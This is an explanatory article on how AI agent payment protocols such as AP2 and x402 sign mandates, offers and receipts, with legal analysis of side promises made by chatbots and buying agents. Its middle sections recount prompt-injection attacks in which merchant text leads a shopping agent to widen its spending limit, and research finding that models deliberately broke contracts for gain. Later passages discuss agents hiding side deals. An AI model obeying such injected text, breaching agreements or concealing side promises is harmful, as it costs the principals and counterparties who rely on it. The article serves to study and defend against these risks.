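Several new payment protocols for AI agents produce signed records as part of the payment. Suppliers may see little reason to sign extra statements for their customers, but they do want to get paid.

These records have a different purpose from a deal record. They can prove that the company authorised a payment of $3,400, that the payment went through, or that a seller claims to have delivered. They contain the 15% restocking fee only if the protocol has a field for such terms and the supplier fills it in.

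### The chair order under AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as an open standard in 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and work on the protocol continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys. Version 0.2 has a *checkout mandate*, which authorises the purchase, and a *payment mandate*, which authorises the payment. Many web pages still describe the first version's "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

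The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

| AP2 role | In the chair purchase | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The delegate | Builds the order and drafts the mandates |
| Merchant | The supplier | Signs the order and completes it |
| Credential provider | The company's digital wallet | Releases the means of payment |
| Merchant payment processor | The supplier's card processor | Takes the payment |
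| Trusted surface | An approval screen | Shows the mandates to a person and obtains consent |

The approval screen has to run on ordinary software, without a language model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behaviour, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker.

AP2 has two modes. In the *human-present* mode, someone at the company approves the finished order:

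1. The delegate and the supplier put the order together.
2. The supplier writes the order as a file called a *checkout* and signs it.
3. The delegate picks one of the payment methods in the company's wallet.
4. The delegate drafts both mandates. The checkout mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash, and the payment mandate contains the same hash.
5. The approval screen shows the drafts to a person. If that person agrees, the software behind the screen signs them.
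6. The wallet checks the payment mandate and gives the delegate a payment token for this purchase.
7. The delegate sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier, which confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout and starts the payment.
8. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, takes the payment and signs a *payment receipt*.
9. The supplier signs a *checkout receipt*.

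The main fields of the payment mandate for the chairs would look roughly like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "9d41...",
  "payee": {"id": "supplier_1", "name": "Example Supplier"},
  "payment_amount": {"amount": 340000, "currency": "USD"},
  "payment_instrument": {"id": "card_1", "type": "card"}
}
```

The `transaction_id` is the hash of the supplier's signed checkout. The hashes wouldn't match if the delegate tried to use this mandate for a different order, or if the supplier changed the restocking fee in the checkout after the company approved it. The mandate itself has no field for returns.

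The signature in step 5 can come from the person or from the agent's provider. A person who has a digital credential, for example from a bank, can sign with its key. Otherwise, the provider signs after getting the person's consent on its own screen, and merchants decide which providers to trust. For the chair buyer, that provider is the operator. AP2 requires the operator to keep the key away from the agent, but an operator that holds the key could still sign for a purchase that nobody at the company approved.

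### Where the terms are

Neither receipt contains the terms of the chair order. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, they have these fields:

| | Checkout receipt | Payment receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The supplier | The processor |
| Result | Success or error | Success or error |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Reference | Hash of the checkout mandate | Hash of the payment mandate |
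| Identifier | Order number | Payment number, sometimes with confirmation numbers from the processor and card network |
| Recipients | The delegate | The delegate, the wallet and sometimes the card network |

The restocking fee is in the supplier's checkout, which is inside the checkout mandate. The company has to use the hash in the checkout receipt to identify the right mandate. Without the mandate, the checkout receipt shows only that an order succeeded. Neither receipt shows that any chairs arrived, so the company still needs a delivery note.

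AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to whatever shopping protocol the two sides use. The example in its documentation is a checkout for a $199 pair of trainers, which lists the items, the total, "Standard Shipping" and a return policy of "30-day returns". A chair supplier could truthfully sign the same return policy without telling the company about the 15% fee.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires a checkout to include the items, the totals and links to documents such as the terms of service. A field for policies, including returns, is optional. If the supplier leaves it out, the delegate has to follow the links to find the policies. The supplier's signature then covers the web address but not the page at that address, so the checkout would also need a hash of the page, as in Grigg's contract.

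UCP places the supplier's signature inside the checkout mandate. The supplier takes the checkout, leaves out a field reserved for AP2, and writes the rest in the canonical form defined by Rundgren and colleagues. It then signs the result and puts the signature in the reserved field. The checkout mandate must contain the whole checkout, so the signature on the buyer's side also covers the supplier's signature. A single file can therefore show that the supplier offered certain terms and that the buyer's side approved exactly that offer.

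The signature covers every other field in the checkout, even fields that a program doesn't recognise. If software along the way dropped an unfamiliar field, such as one for free assembly, the signature check would fail. Once both sides agree to use the extension, UCP bars them from switching back to an unsigned checkout, and the supplier must reject any order without a mandate.

The supplier signs first under this arrangement, so it risks the company using its offer to shop around. A UCP checkout limits this risk by expiring after six hours unless the supplier sets another time.

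### Buying while nobody is watching

In the *autonomous* mode, the company approves limits in advance and the delegate completes the purchase alone. The company could use this mode to buy 40 chairs as soon as the price falls to $85.

The person approves *open* mandates, which contain the limits and the delegate's public key. When the delegate finds a suitable order, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its secret key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open one, so anyone checking it can trace the purchase to the limits the person approved. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the delegate's secret key.

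For the chairs, the limits might be:

| Type of limit | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Two named suppliers | The supplier |
| Items | 40 chairs, model K2 | The supplier |
| Amount | At most $3,400 | The wallet |
| Allowed payees | The same two suppliers | The wallet |
| Payment date | By 30 April | The wallet |

AP2's limit on items requires the checkout to contain the listed items in the listed quantities and nothing else, so an order that added the maintenance plan as an extra item would fail. But the supplier could mention the plan in the policy text instead, which the limit doesn't cover. The $30 monthly charges should then need their own authorisation, unless the supplier collects them outside AP2.

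AP2 doesn't define a limit on restocking fees. Anyone can define a new type of limit, but a merchant that doesn't recognise it must treat the check as failed and can then ask for a person to approve the order. A company that insisted on "no restocking fee" would be safe, but it would have to approve most orders by hand until suppliers supported that limit.

It's also a little awkward that the supplier, which wants the sale, checks whether its own checkout meets the company's limits. The company can repeat the check later if it has the documents. The spending limit goes to the wallet, not directly to the supplier, which helps keep it out of the bargaining. A supplier that processes its own payments might still learn the limit, but only after the two sides have agreed on the price.

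The delegate could also use the same open mandates at both suppliers and end up with 80 chairs. AP2 forbids the delegate from attempting a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Ordinary software should enforce this rule and prevent the language model from accessing the receipts. Wallets and processors may also reject a second order, but they don't have to.

### What AP2 proves in a dispute

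Suppose the company returns ten chairs in June and the supplier deducts 25%. AP2 sets out the checks on the documents:

1. Repeat the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate, including any limits.
2. Calculate the hash of the signed checkout again.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of this checkout mandate.
4. Check the payment mandate against the hash of the checkout.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of this payment mandate.

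If everything matches and the checkout includes a 15% fee, the company has strong evidence, because the supplier signed the checkout and later confirmed the order. If the checkout only promises "30-day returns", the same five checks succeed but don't settle the dispute.

The signatures show what data the approval screen received, but the screen could have displayed that data badly or in tiny print. The designers therefore overstate slightly when they describe the documents as evidence of what the user and each role saw.

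AP2 doesn't cover the negotiation, so a supplier's promise of free assembly isn't recorded unless someone adds it to the checkout. The specification also leaves open how long anyone must keep the documents, how to retrieve them and how a dispute should proceed. It lists only the delegate and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate and its receipt, and includes an automatic way to request them only as a suggestion for a later version.

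The wallet gives the company a partial way to check the deal without relying on the delegate. The wallet receives the payment mandate, which contains the hash of the checkout. If the company gets this mandate from the wallet, it can ask the supplier for the checkout and compare the hashes. This works only if the wallet is independent, but AP2 allows one business to play several or all of the roles. An operator could run the delegate, the approval screen and the wallet, which would also make collusion easier.

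The documentation is inconsistent in places. For example, AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which a program could read as $100.50 or as about one dollar. UCP notes another conflict, over which signature methods AP2 permits. Until the designers fix such problems, one program could treat an order as valid while another treats it as invalid.

### x402's signed offers and receipts

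x402 is a protocol for small purchases on the web. Its name comes from a little-used web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Suppose that before ordering, the delegate wants a list of current chair prices from a website that charges one cent. It requests the page, and the site replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The delegate repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The site, or a separate service called a *facilitator*, checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The site then sends the list.

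Signed records are an optional extra, described in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*. A site that turns them on signs an offer when it asks for payment and a receipt when it delivers:

| Information | Offer | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Web address requested | Yes | Yes |
| Blockchain network | Yes | Yes |
| Type of payment | Yes | No |
| Amount | Yes | No |
| Seller's payment address | Yes | No |
| Buyer's wallet address | No | Yes |
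| Time | When the offer expires | When the site issued the receipt |
| Transaction hash | No | Only if the site turns it on |
| Content delivered | No | No |

The transaction hash identifies the payment on the blockchain. x402 receipts leave it out by default for privacy, but they still include the buyer's wallet address.

With both records, the company can prove that the site offered something at this address for one cent and later stated that it had served the address to the company's wallet. The two records alone can't prove that the company paid one cent. x402's software for comparing them checks the web address, the network, the buyer's wallet and the receipt's age, which must be less than an hour by default. It doesn't compare amounts, and the receipt doesn't identify a particular offer. If the site raised its price from one cent to five within the hour, the same receipt would match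 both offers.

The blockchain can fill this gap. If the receipt includes the transaction hash, the company can look up the payment and see the amount. Otherwise it can search for a transfer made at about the right time from its wallet to the payment address in the offer. This should work for an occasional purchase, but the match could be ambiguous if a delegate buys hundreds of pages an hour from the same site.

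Such a search would not help with a dispute over the content. The site's software signs the receipt automatically when a paid request succeeds, and the receipt contains no hash of the response. The company would hold the same receipt even if the chair prices were a year out of date or the page were blank. Basu's and Figuera's receipts include a hash of the result, so x402 could presumably add one.

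The company also has to know whose key signed the receipt. In one of the two formats, the seller publishes its key on its website. In the other, the checking software calculates the signer's address from the signature, but the address doesn't show who the signer was. x402 therefore suggests that sellers using this format list the signing address on their websites.

Like AP2's checkout receipt, an x402 receipt goes to the delegate. The company would have to set up the delegate's software to save a copy somewhere that the delegate can't edit.

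### Who signs in other payment schemes

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares AP2 and x402 with two other schemes. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets an agent complete a purchase through a merchant's existing checkout. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) resembles x402 but works with different payment methods.

| Protocol | Who signs or issues what | What it covers |
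|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant signs the checkout, the buyer's side signs the mandates, and the merchant and processor sign receipts | The purchase, its payment and any terms in the checkout |
| ACP | Software can sign its requests, and the buyer's side supplies a limited payment token | The token limits the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry date |
| MPP | The service issues a payment demand and a receipt, and the buyer's software presents a credential | Payment for a particular web request |
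| x402 with the optional extra | The buyer signs the payment, and the seller signs an offer and a receipt | The price offered, and the seller's statement that it served a web address |

Under ACP, the merchant keeps the official version of the checkout. The token could stop the supplier from taking more than $3,400, but the company would have to rely on the supplier's system for the terms. For a buyer worried about a misleading delegate, the supplier's record is still better than the delegate's summary, though it would help less in a dispute with the supplier.

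### How widely people use them

x402 has by far the most published figures. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports data from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. Payments on Base, a blockchain developed with the help of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million in total by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The x402 foundation started in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

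The amounts are small. TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, found 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, totaling about $52.7 million, an average of 26 cents each. Visa gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each. It also reports that MPP handled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

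*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of x402 payments can't measure adoption, because someone who benefits from a high count can inflate it. For example, a developer could have two of its own programs pay each other all day.

These figures also count payments, not signed receipts, which each seller has to turn on. Experience with payments of a few cents may not apply to a $3,400 furniture order with a delivery date and a return policy.

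AP2 suits the chair order better but has less of a track record. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) could not find a complete public deployment of it, even a prototype. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Aviv and colleagues therefore built their own AP2 test system, with five arrangements of agents and tools. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high risk in at least one arrangement, and covered all eight in five demonstrations.

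In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping agent has a component that should flag any proposed mandate that exceeds the user's limit, but a careless update to the component's instructions lets it accept exceptions that seem justified. A dishonest merchant then writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.

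The agent copies this into an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no limit on who can receive the money. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50, with extra room for checkout. The user sees no warning and approves. Later, the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Nobody has forged a signature, and the charge is within the limit the user approved, so all of AP2's checks succeed. In a dispute, the documents would support the merchant.

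A deal record wouldn't have prevented this purchase either, since it would accurately record the $80 price and the error was in the mandate before any deal existed. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed rules outside the language model compare the mandate with the user's request, and that a limit never be raised because of a merchant's text. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and indicate when anyone could receive the money.

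Another demonstration relied on unsigned data. AP2 payments can carry information about fraud risk, and in Google's sample code the shopping agent could change it freely. In the demonstration, a thief with a stolen card wrote that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check, so the payment companies skipped that check. The signature on Basu's receipts similarly left out the number of results.

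In a third case, the agent accepted a web address that differed from the correct one by one character. The address led it to a service using the older version of AP2, which lacked some of the new protections. Every later signature check succeeded. Aviv and colleagues also cite two studies of that older version. In one, Debi and colleagues used hidden instructions to change an agent's product rankings and extract user data despite the signed mandates. In the other, Lan and colleagues found ways to reuse mandates or attach them to a different context.

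These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed in practice, because the researchers chose the weaknesses in the test system. Answers from eight outside experts led to the original severity level in 111 of 120 ratings, which gives some support to the risk ratings but is not evidence of how often attacks would succeed.

Jiang and colleagues modelled AP2, ACP, MPP and x402 in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a rule holds however an attacker delays, repeats or mixes up messages. If the proof fails, the program can produce a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. Across 86 cases, the researchers reproduced 46 known problems or deliberate test cases and found 40 previously undocumented problems. They then tested ten representative findings with working code or detailed step-by-step runs.

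x402's rules for the Cardano blockchain recommend, but don't require, that a seller wait for the blockchain to confirm a payment before delivering. A seller can therefore deliver while the payment is still pending, and the network can later drop the payment. If the seller had also turned on signed receipts, the buyer could have a genuine receipt for a payment that never went through. When Jiang and colleagues changed the model to require confirmation, they used Tamarin to prove that the problem was gone and that ordinary purchases still worked.

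This kind of proof is good at finding places where two documents should refer to the same thing but nothing requires them to. It would be less useful for the $80 camera, where all the documents agree. Aviv and colleagues make this point about any formal analysis that starts from the signed documents and leaves out how the agent came to write them.

Other researchers have tested x402 and found security flaws. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tried five attacks on private blockchains, a public test network and live services. All five worked, resulting in either a service that nobody had paid for or a buyer who paid and received nothing. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, identified four kinds of flaw, including one that lets a payment for one resource be used for another. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026)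 tested operating facilitators against eight security rules and found widespread violations.

A buyer who pays and gets nothing would usually have no receipt, because an x402 seller signs one only after a successful request. The payment would still appear on the blockchain, so a company that compared its payments with its receipts would find the payment without a matching receipt. If each page costs one cent, the company might reasonably decide not to pursue a refund and tell its agent to stop buying from that site.

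## Promises made in free text

Two side promises in the chair purchase, free assembly and an order for 40 more chairs in autumn, are not in any signed record. Suppose the supplier's agent also promised the delegate's operator $5 a chair, $200 in total, if the delegate stopped haggling and ordered that day.

| Side promise | Who gains | Who has a reason to leave it out of the record |
|---|---|---|
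| Free assembly | The company | The supplier, which has to do the work |
| 40 more chairs in autumn | The supplier | The delegate, if it made the promise without permission to get a lower price |
| $5 a chair for the operator | The operator | The operator and the supplier |

The signed order can pass every check described so far and still omit all three, because each check starts from the finished file, not the conversation that led to it.

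### When an agent's words bind its principal

An agent with *actual authority* has its principal's permission to make a promise, and that permission can be implied. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent who must send a document by overnight mail and may choose the carrier because nobody named one. A delegate told to buy 40 chairs can presumably agree to a delivery date, but it probably can't promise a second order.

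The company may have to honour the second order anyway under the rule of *apparent authority*, which binds a business if it leads outsiders to believe that its agent may make the deal. Riedl and Desai mention job titles, business cards and email signatures as the kind of evidence a seller can rely on. A company creates much the same impression when it gives its delegate an address at its own domain and pays for whatever the delegate orders. The delegate can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

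Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal or the other side, which gives them a reason to be careful. Nobody can collect money from an AI agent, so the loss falls on the company, the supplier or the operator. Riedl and Desai expect online shops' software interfaces to stop many mistakes, since a shop checks who is paying before it completes an order. But they note that an AI agent may negotiate and make promises before that check, as both agents did in the chair chat.

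The outsider's belief also has to be reasonable. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot had no permission to give discounts. According to a social media post, a customer spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally stand behind their chatbots, because they choose and supervise the software while customers can't tell which promises it may make. But she considers this case easier to resolve because of how the customer got the discount. A supplier's offer to assemble 40 chairs for free is far more ordinary, and the company would have little reason to doubt it.

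### Air Canada and BMW Toronto

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but the page it linked to said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

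In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot.

The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that the airline carelessly gave false information and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. It did not decide that the chatbot's promise was part of the contract, although people often cite the case as proof that such promises are binding. The chair buyer could try the same argument if the supplier's agent wrongly said that returns were free, but it would have a harder time than Moffatt because it signed an order with a 15% fee. The tribunal handles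 small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

Neither side produced much evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but only an account of a telephone call with an Air Canada employee to show that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way. The tribunal accepted that figure because the airline, which knew its own fares, offered no other. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not produce them, so its contractual defence failed.

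The BMW Toronto dispute of 2026 never reached a court. Facing an expensive repair to his 2021 BMW X3, Zack Giacomelli asked the dealership whether it would buy the car back. He received a text from "Quinn", and The Drive reports that he did not know Quinn was a chatbot. Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he then asked for C$28,000, and Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 to settle the deal.

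A salesperson called moments later to withdraw the offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the price the dealership would pay. The dealership reinstated its original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

It isn't clear how a court would have interpreted the texts. Asking for a higher price normally counts as rejecting the first offer, so the C$27,162.79 offer may no longer have been available. "Sounds reasonable" could be an acceptance of C$28,000 or a polite remark before a meeting. A deal record with a price field and two signatures would have settled both questions, probably by showing that the two sides had not yet agreed on anything.

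KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes an American company that also paid after a journalist called. Choice Home Warranty's chatbot agreed to pay Robert Brown $3,000 towards a new air conditioner, but the company at first refused because the software was new and had been confusing people. The head of Utah's consumer protection agency told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices. Publicity evidently helps individual customers, but a broadcaster is unlikely to cover a company's dispute over chair assembly.

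### When a court looks beyond the signed order

Even if the supplier's agent had authority to promise free assembly, the supplier can still point to the signed order and say that assembly isn't in it.

In the United States and other common-law countries, the *parol evidence rule* limits the use of earlier promises to change a written contract. For sales of goods in American law, the rule is roughly that neither side can use an earlier promise to contradict the terms in an order if both intended the order as the final statement of those terms. An earlier promise that only adds something can still count, unless the court finds that both sides meant the order to be their complete agreement.

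The rule would exclude a promise of free returns because it contradicts the 15% fee. The company has a chance of enforcing a promise of free assembly, since nothing in the order contradicts it. The supplier would reply that two careful businesses would have included something as valuable as the assembly of 40 chairs in the order.

Despite the rule, a court may look at the chat to work out what an ambiguous term means, such as the delivery date of 14 May, or to find evidence of fraud or of a mistake in writing down the terms. The rule also doesn't cover promises made after the order, so a message on 21 April offering free assembly would raise different questions, such as whether the contract allows informal changes.

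The company may also have a defence against the autumn order if it signed nothing. In most American states, a contract to sell goods for $500 or more needs written evidence signed by the party resisting it. The delegate's messages might be enough. Between businesses, a written confirmation from the supplier can also be enough if the company has reason to know what it contains and does not object in writing within ten days. A company that lets its delegate file the supplier's emails unread could therefore lose this defence without knowing it had one. It could still argue that "we'll take another 40 in autumn" was a forecast and not a commitment.

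The outcome may differ if the supplier is abroad. The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, or CISG, covers most sales between businesses in different member countries unless they opt out. More than 90 countries have joined, though the United Kingdom has not. The CISG doesn't require a written contract, and a party can prove its terms by any means, including witnesses. A court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the negotiations, to determine what the parties intended.

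An American appeal court applied this approach in *MCC-Marble Ceramic Center v. Ceramica Nuova d'Agostino* (1998). A Florida retailer had signed an Italian tile maker's order form with standard terms in Italian on the back. The retailer said that neither side had meant those terms to apply, and people who had represented the tile maker supported this claim in sworn statements. The court held that the CISG required it to consider this evidence and that the parol evidence rule did not apply. The chair chat is therefore more useful under the CISG to whichever side it favours.

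Businesses can reduce the uncertainty with an *entire-agreement clause*, which states that the document contains everything the parties agreed and replaces all earlier promises. In common-law countries, such a clause is strong evidence that the order is complete. Under the CISG, it can have a similar effect if both sides intended it to. It usually doesn't prevent a claim that one side lied to get the other to sign, although some clauses also state that neither side relied on anything outside the document. Consumer law often limits what these clauses can do.

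The chair order may already contain such a clause, because it refers to the supplier's terms of sale, and many standard terms include one. The delegate could then negotiate free assembly and cancel that promise by signing the order.

### What the UNCITRAL model law adds

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law is a template that countries can enact, so it binds nobody by itself. It covers systems that can act without a person reviewing each step, and it applies to negotiation as well as to the final contract. Under Articles 5 and 6, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it or its terms are in computer code.

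Article 7 attributes each action to a person, and the parties can agree on a procedure for doing so. Otherwise, it attributes the action to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide by UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors for identifying this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The promise of an autumn order would therefore probably count as the company's act. If the delegate accepted $5 a chair for its operator, the same factors might make that the operator's act.

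If a promise is linked to the company, existing contract law still determines whether the company must keep it. UNCITRAL also left the law of agency in place. The model law doesn't cover the relationship between a user and the business that supplies the system, so the company would have to rely on other law to recover the operator's $200.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, is more directly relevant to side promises. It prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. UNCITRAL notes that a party could use this rule to deny that a term in an unexpected message became part of the contract.

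The British shop could probably have used Article 8 to escape the 80% discount. The chair buyer would find it harder to escape the autumn order, because buyers often mention future business and the supplier may have had no reason to doubt that this buyer had approved the order. The BMW case falls between the two, since a car owner may not know what a dealer would normally pay.

Businesses can also write their own rules into their contracts, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms they could copy. It is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, and the European Law Institute has not adopted it. The parties can list which systems may bind them and define an "unexpected outcome", for example as an action outside the limits set in the contract. One option releases a party from an unexpected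 outcome only if it promptly notifies the other side.

The company and the supplier could agree in such terms that no agent may commit either of them to future orders. The company would still have to learn of the promise in time to give notice. According to the draft, these arrangements also cost too much for a single purchase. A marketplace could spread that cost by putting the terms in the rules that all its buyers and sellers accept.

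### How models treat the promises they make

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested how well models write contracts and whether they keep them. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer bargain in free text for up to 50 rounds over weekly deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, with the customer paying and the caterer cooking in alternate weeks. In the harder versions, ingredients change in price, spoil or fail to arrive, and only the caterer knows how likely these events are.

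Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol bargained in every pairing across six versions of the game. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts left a party worse off than no deal would have. In one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

The models could have protected themselves with contingency clauses, such as a lower payment after a short delivery or permission to substitute another dish. They added such clauses only when the prompt encouraged it, and even then the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

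The chair order has a similar gap, since it has no term for late delivery. The delegate may ask about this in the chat and be told that the supplier would "sort something out", which leaves the company with a vague side promise instead of the clause it needed. Sajja and Zimmermann did not test how often this happens, because the caterer had to put its final offer in a formal contract.

The researchers tested whether models keep their promises, using 180 contracts they had generated. Each model played against programs with fixed behaviour, including one that kept the contract for as long as the model did. Against this cooperative partner, the share of games in which the model broke the contract first ranged from 16% for Gemini as the caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6-Sol as the customer. GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. It averaged a value of $366, compared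 with $344 for a program that kept its side of the deal.

Difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since the models broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to comply as when they had a 55% chance. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, Sajja and Zimmermann classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' as deliberate. In one example, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and then stopped.

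The researchers had prompted the models to maximise their own gain, and the game had no courts, reviews or repeat customers. When they told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%. This usually reduced the models' earnings, especially when they played the caterer.

All of these contracts were in writing, and both sides could see them. An agent that breaks a recorded promise to save money has even less reason to keep one that the other side can't prove. The study did not measure this, but it suggests that a buyer shouldn't treat a friendly assurance from a supplier's agent like a term in the order.

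### Secret side letters

Auditors have dealt with side promises for decades. For example, a software company wants to report a sale before the quarter ends, but the customer hesitates. A salesperson gets the customer to sign the standard contract by providing a separate letter that lets the customer cancel or get a refund. The company's accountants see only the contract, so they record a sale that may never bring in any money.

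Informix, an American database company, made a series of such deals in the 1990s. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that employees had used side agreements to give customers refund rights and other concessions, and had also backdated contracts and used other improper methods. In November 1997, Informix corrected its accounts for several years, changing a reported 1996 profit of about $98 million to a loss of about $74 million.

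The customers' signatures on the main contracts could be genuine, and an auditor who checked them would still have learned nothing about the refund rights. Both parties to a side letter know about it, and both may prefer to keep quiet.

Auditors therefore ask about what the contract leaves out. American auditing standards suggest asking customers to confirm the main terms and the absence of side agreements, and specifically mention rights to return goods. Many companies also have their sales staff regularly sign statements that they have made no side deals. Staff can sign falsely, but they can't then excuse a side deal by saying that nobody asked about it.

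### Five remedies and how they fail

A chair buyer could try several methods to deal with side promises:

| Remedy | Free assembly | Autumn order | $5 a chair for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire-agreement field | Probably cancels it | Probably cancels it | No effect |
| Hash of the transcript | Preserves the evidence | Preserves the evidence | Helps only if the agents discussed it there |
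| Structured messages only | Possible only if there is a field for it | Possible only if there is a field for it | Moves it to another channel |
| Signed statement that nothing else was promised | May weaken the company's claim | Protects the company | Useful only if the statement covers it |
| A model that searches the transcript | May find it | May find it | May find it if the agents discussed it there |

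The simplest option is an *entire-agreement field*. The schema could include `"entire_agreement": true`, defined as cancelling all earlier promises. This would probably free the company from the autumn order, but it would also cancel the free assembly. The field favours whichever side made the more generous promises in the chat, which will often be a seller trying to win an order. It doesn't affect the payment to the operator, because the company and the supplier can't end the supplier's agreement with a third party by declaring that their own order record is complete.

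Setting the field to true is safer if someone first looks for promises worth keeping. The delegate could list everything that either side offered and move the terms it wants into the order. But the delegate has a reason to leave out promises that it wasn't allowed to make.

*Hashing the transcript* means that both sides save a copy of the messages and put its hash in the order, so neither can later edit the promise of assembly out of the conversation. The company would also have evidence of misconduct that a list of terms cannot show, such as the delegate revealing its spending limit. The two sides have to agree on which messages to include and in what order, and each must leave out its agent's private instructions.

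However, the hash doesn't alert anyone to the promises, so the company still has to get the transcript and read it. The order should also specify whether the transcript is only evidence or part of the contract. The parties can argue later about what evidence proves, but if the transcript is part of the contract, every careless remark in it becomes a possible term, including the one about the autumn order. An order that includes the transcript as a term and also has an entire-agreement field would invite a dispute over which prevails.

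Under a *structured messages only* rule, the agents can exchange prices, dates and other fixed fields but no sentences. Neither agent can promise free assembly or an autumn order unless the schema has a field for it. Experiments by Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this restriction needn't lead to worse deals, at least when agents divide a few goods.

An "other terms" field would allow free text again. Agents could also pass messages through narrower fields, for example by writing "plus 40 in autumn" as the product name. The software can limit the product name field to known model numbers, but it can't stop agents from communicating elsewhere.

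A *signed statement that nothing else was promised* differs from the entire-agreement field, which is meant to cancel earlier promises rather than deny that they were made. If the supplier signs the statement and later demands payment for 40 more chairs, the company can show that the supplier denied any other promises. If the company's delegate signs it, the statement may weaken the company's claim to free assembly.

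The statement "The seller has made no other promise to the buyer" would be true even if the supplier had agreed to pay the operator. The company could therefore ask the supplier to state separately that it has not offered anything to the delegate, its operator or anyone connected with them. A supplier that had made such an offer would have to refuse to sign or sign a false statement, and the false statement would be useful evidence if the payment were ever discovered.

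An honest supplier can also sign a false statement if its ordering system has no record of the chat. The company is safer writing to the supplier directly with an open question, such as "What else did your agent promise us, and what did ours promise you?" This works only if someone at the supplier reads the chat before answering.

The last option is to have *a model search the transcript*. It would list every commitment by either side and report any that are missing from the order. The company should choose the model, so that the operator can't influence the result. The model should quote the source message for each promise, so that ordinary software can check that the message exists. This check guards against invented promises, but the model could still miss real ones.

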